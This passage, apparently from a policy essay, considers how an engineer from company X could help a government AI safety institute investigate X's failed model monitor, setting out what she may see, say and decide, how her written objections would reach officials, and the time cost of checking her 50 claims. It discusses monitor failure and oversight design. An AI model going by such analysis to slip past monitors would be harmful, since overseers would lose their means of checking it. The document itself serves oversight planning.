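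| May see | X's own logs, code and weights | Records that X releases to her for the investigation | The technical evidence she needs to trace the fault |
| May say | How the model and monitor work, and what might have failed | The same, and whether X's answers seem complete | The same, and what the tests show about the cause |
| May decide | Nothing | Nothing | Which tests to run on the cause |

She would not see other employees' confidential statements in any of these roles, or the tests used to determine whether X has repaired the monitor. Three permanent CAISI specialists would estimate the severity instead of her, and a senior official with no stake in X would decide when the model could go back online.

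If she thinks the team is underestimating the danger, she should still be able to object in writing, and her objection should reach that official unedited. In 1986 the NASA officials who gave the final approval for Challenger's launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it.

The strongest objection is that the three specialists may understand too little to make an independent decision. If the engineer chooses which explanation to offer first, describes the monitor in X's terms and tells them which log entries are normal, she may determine their decision without voting. The government would then receive a biased judgement from impartial people, which could be worse than an openly biased one because the public would trust it more.

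Checking her answers would reduce this danger, but it takes time. Suppose she makes 50 claims over the weekend and each takes two hours to check. Three specialists working separately would need about 33 hours for all of them. If only 12 of the claims are reassuring, the specialists could check just those in eight hours, though they might miss an honest mistake among the rest. If they can't check even those 12, they should treat the model as unsafe and keep it offline, which could seriously harm X and its customers if she was right.
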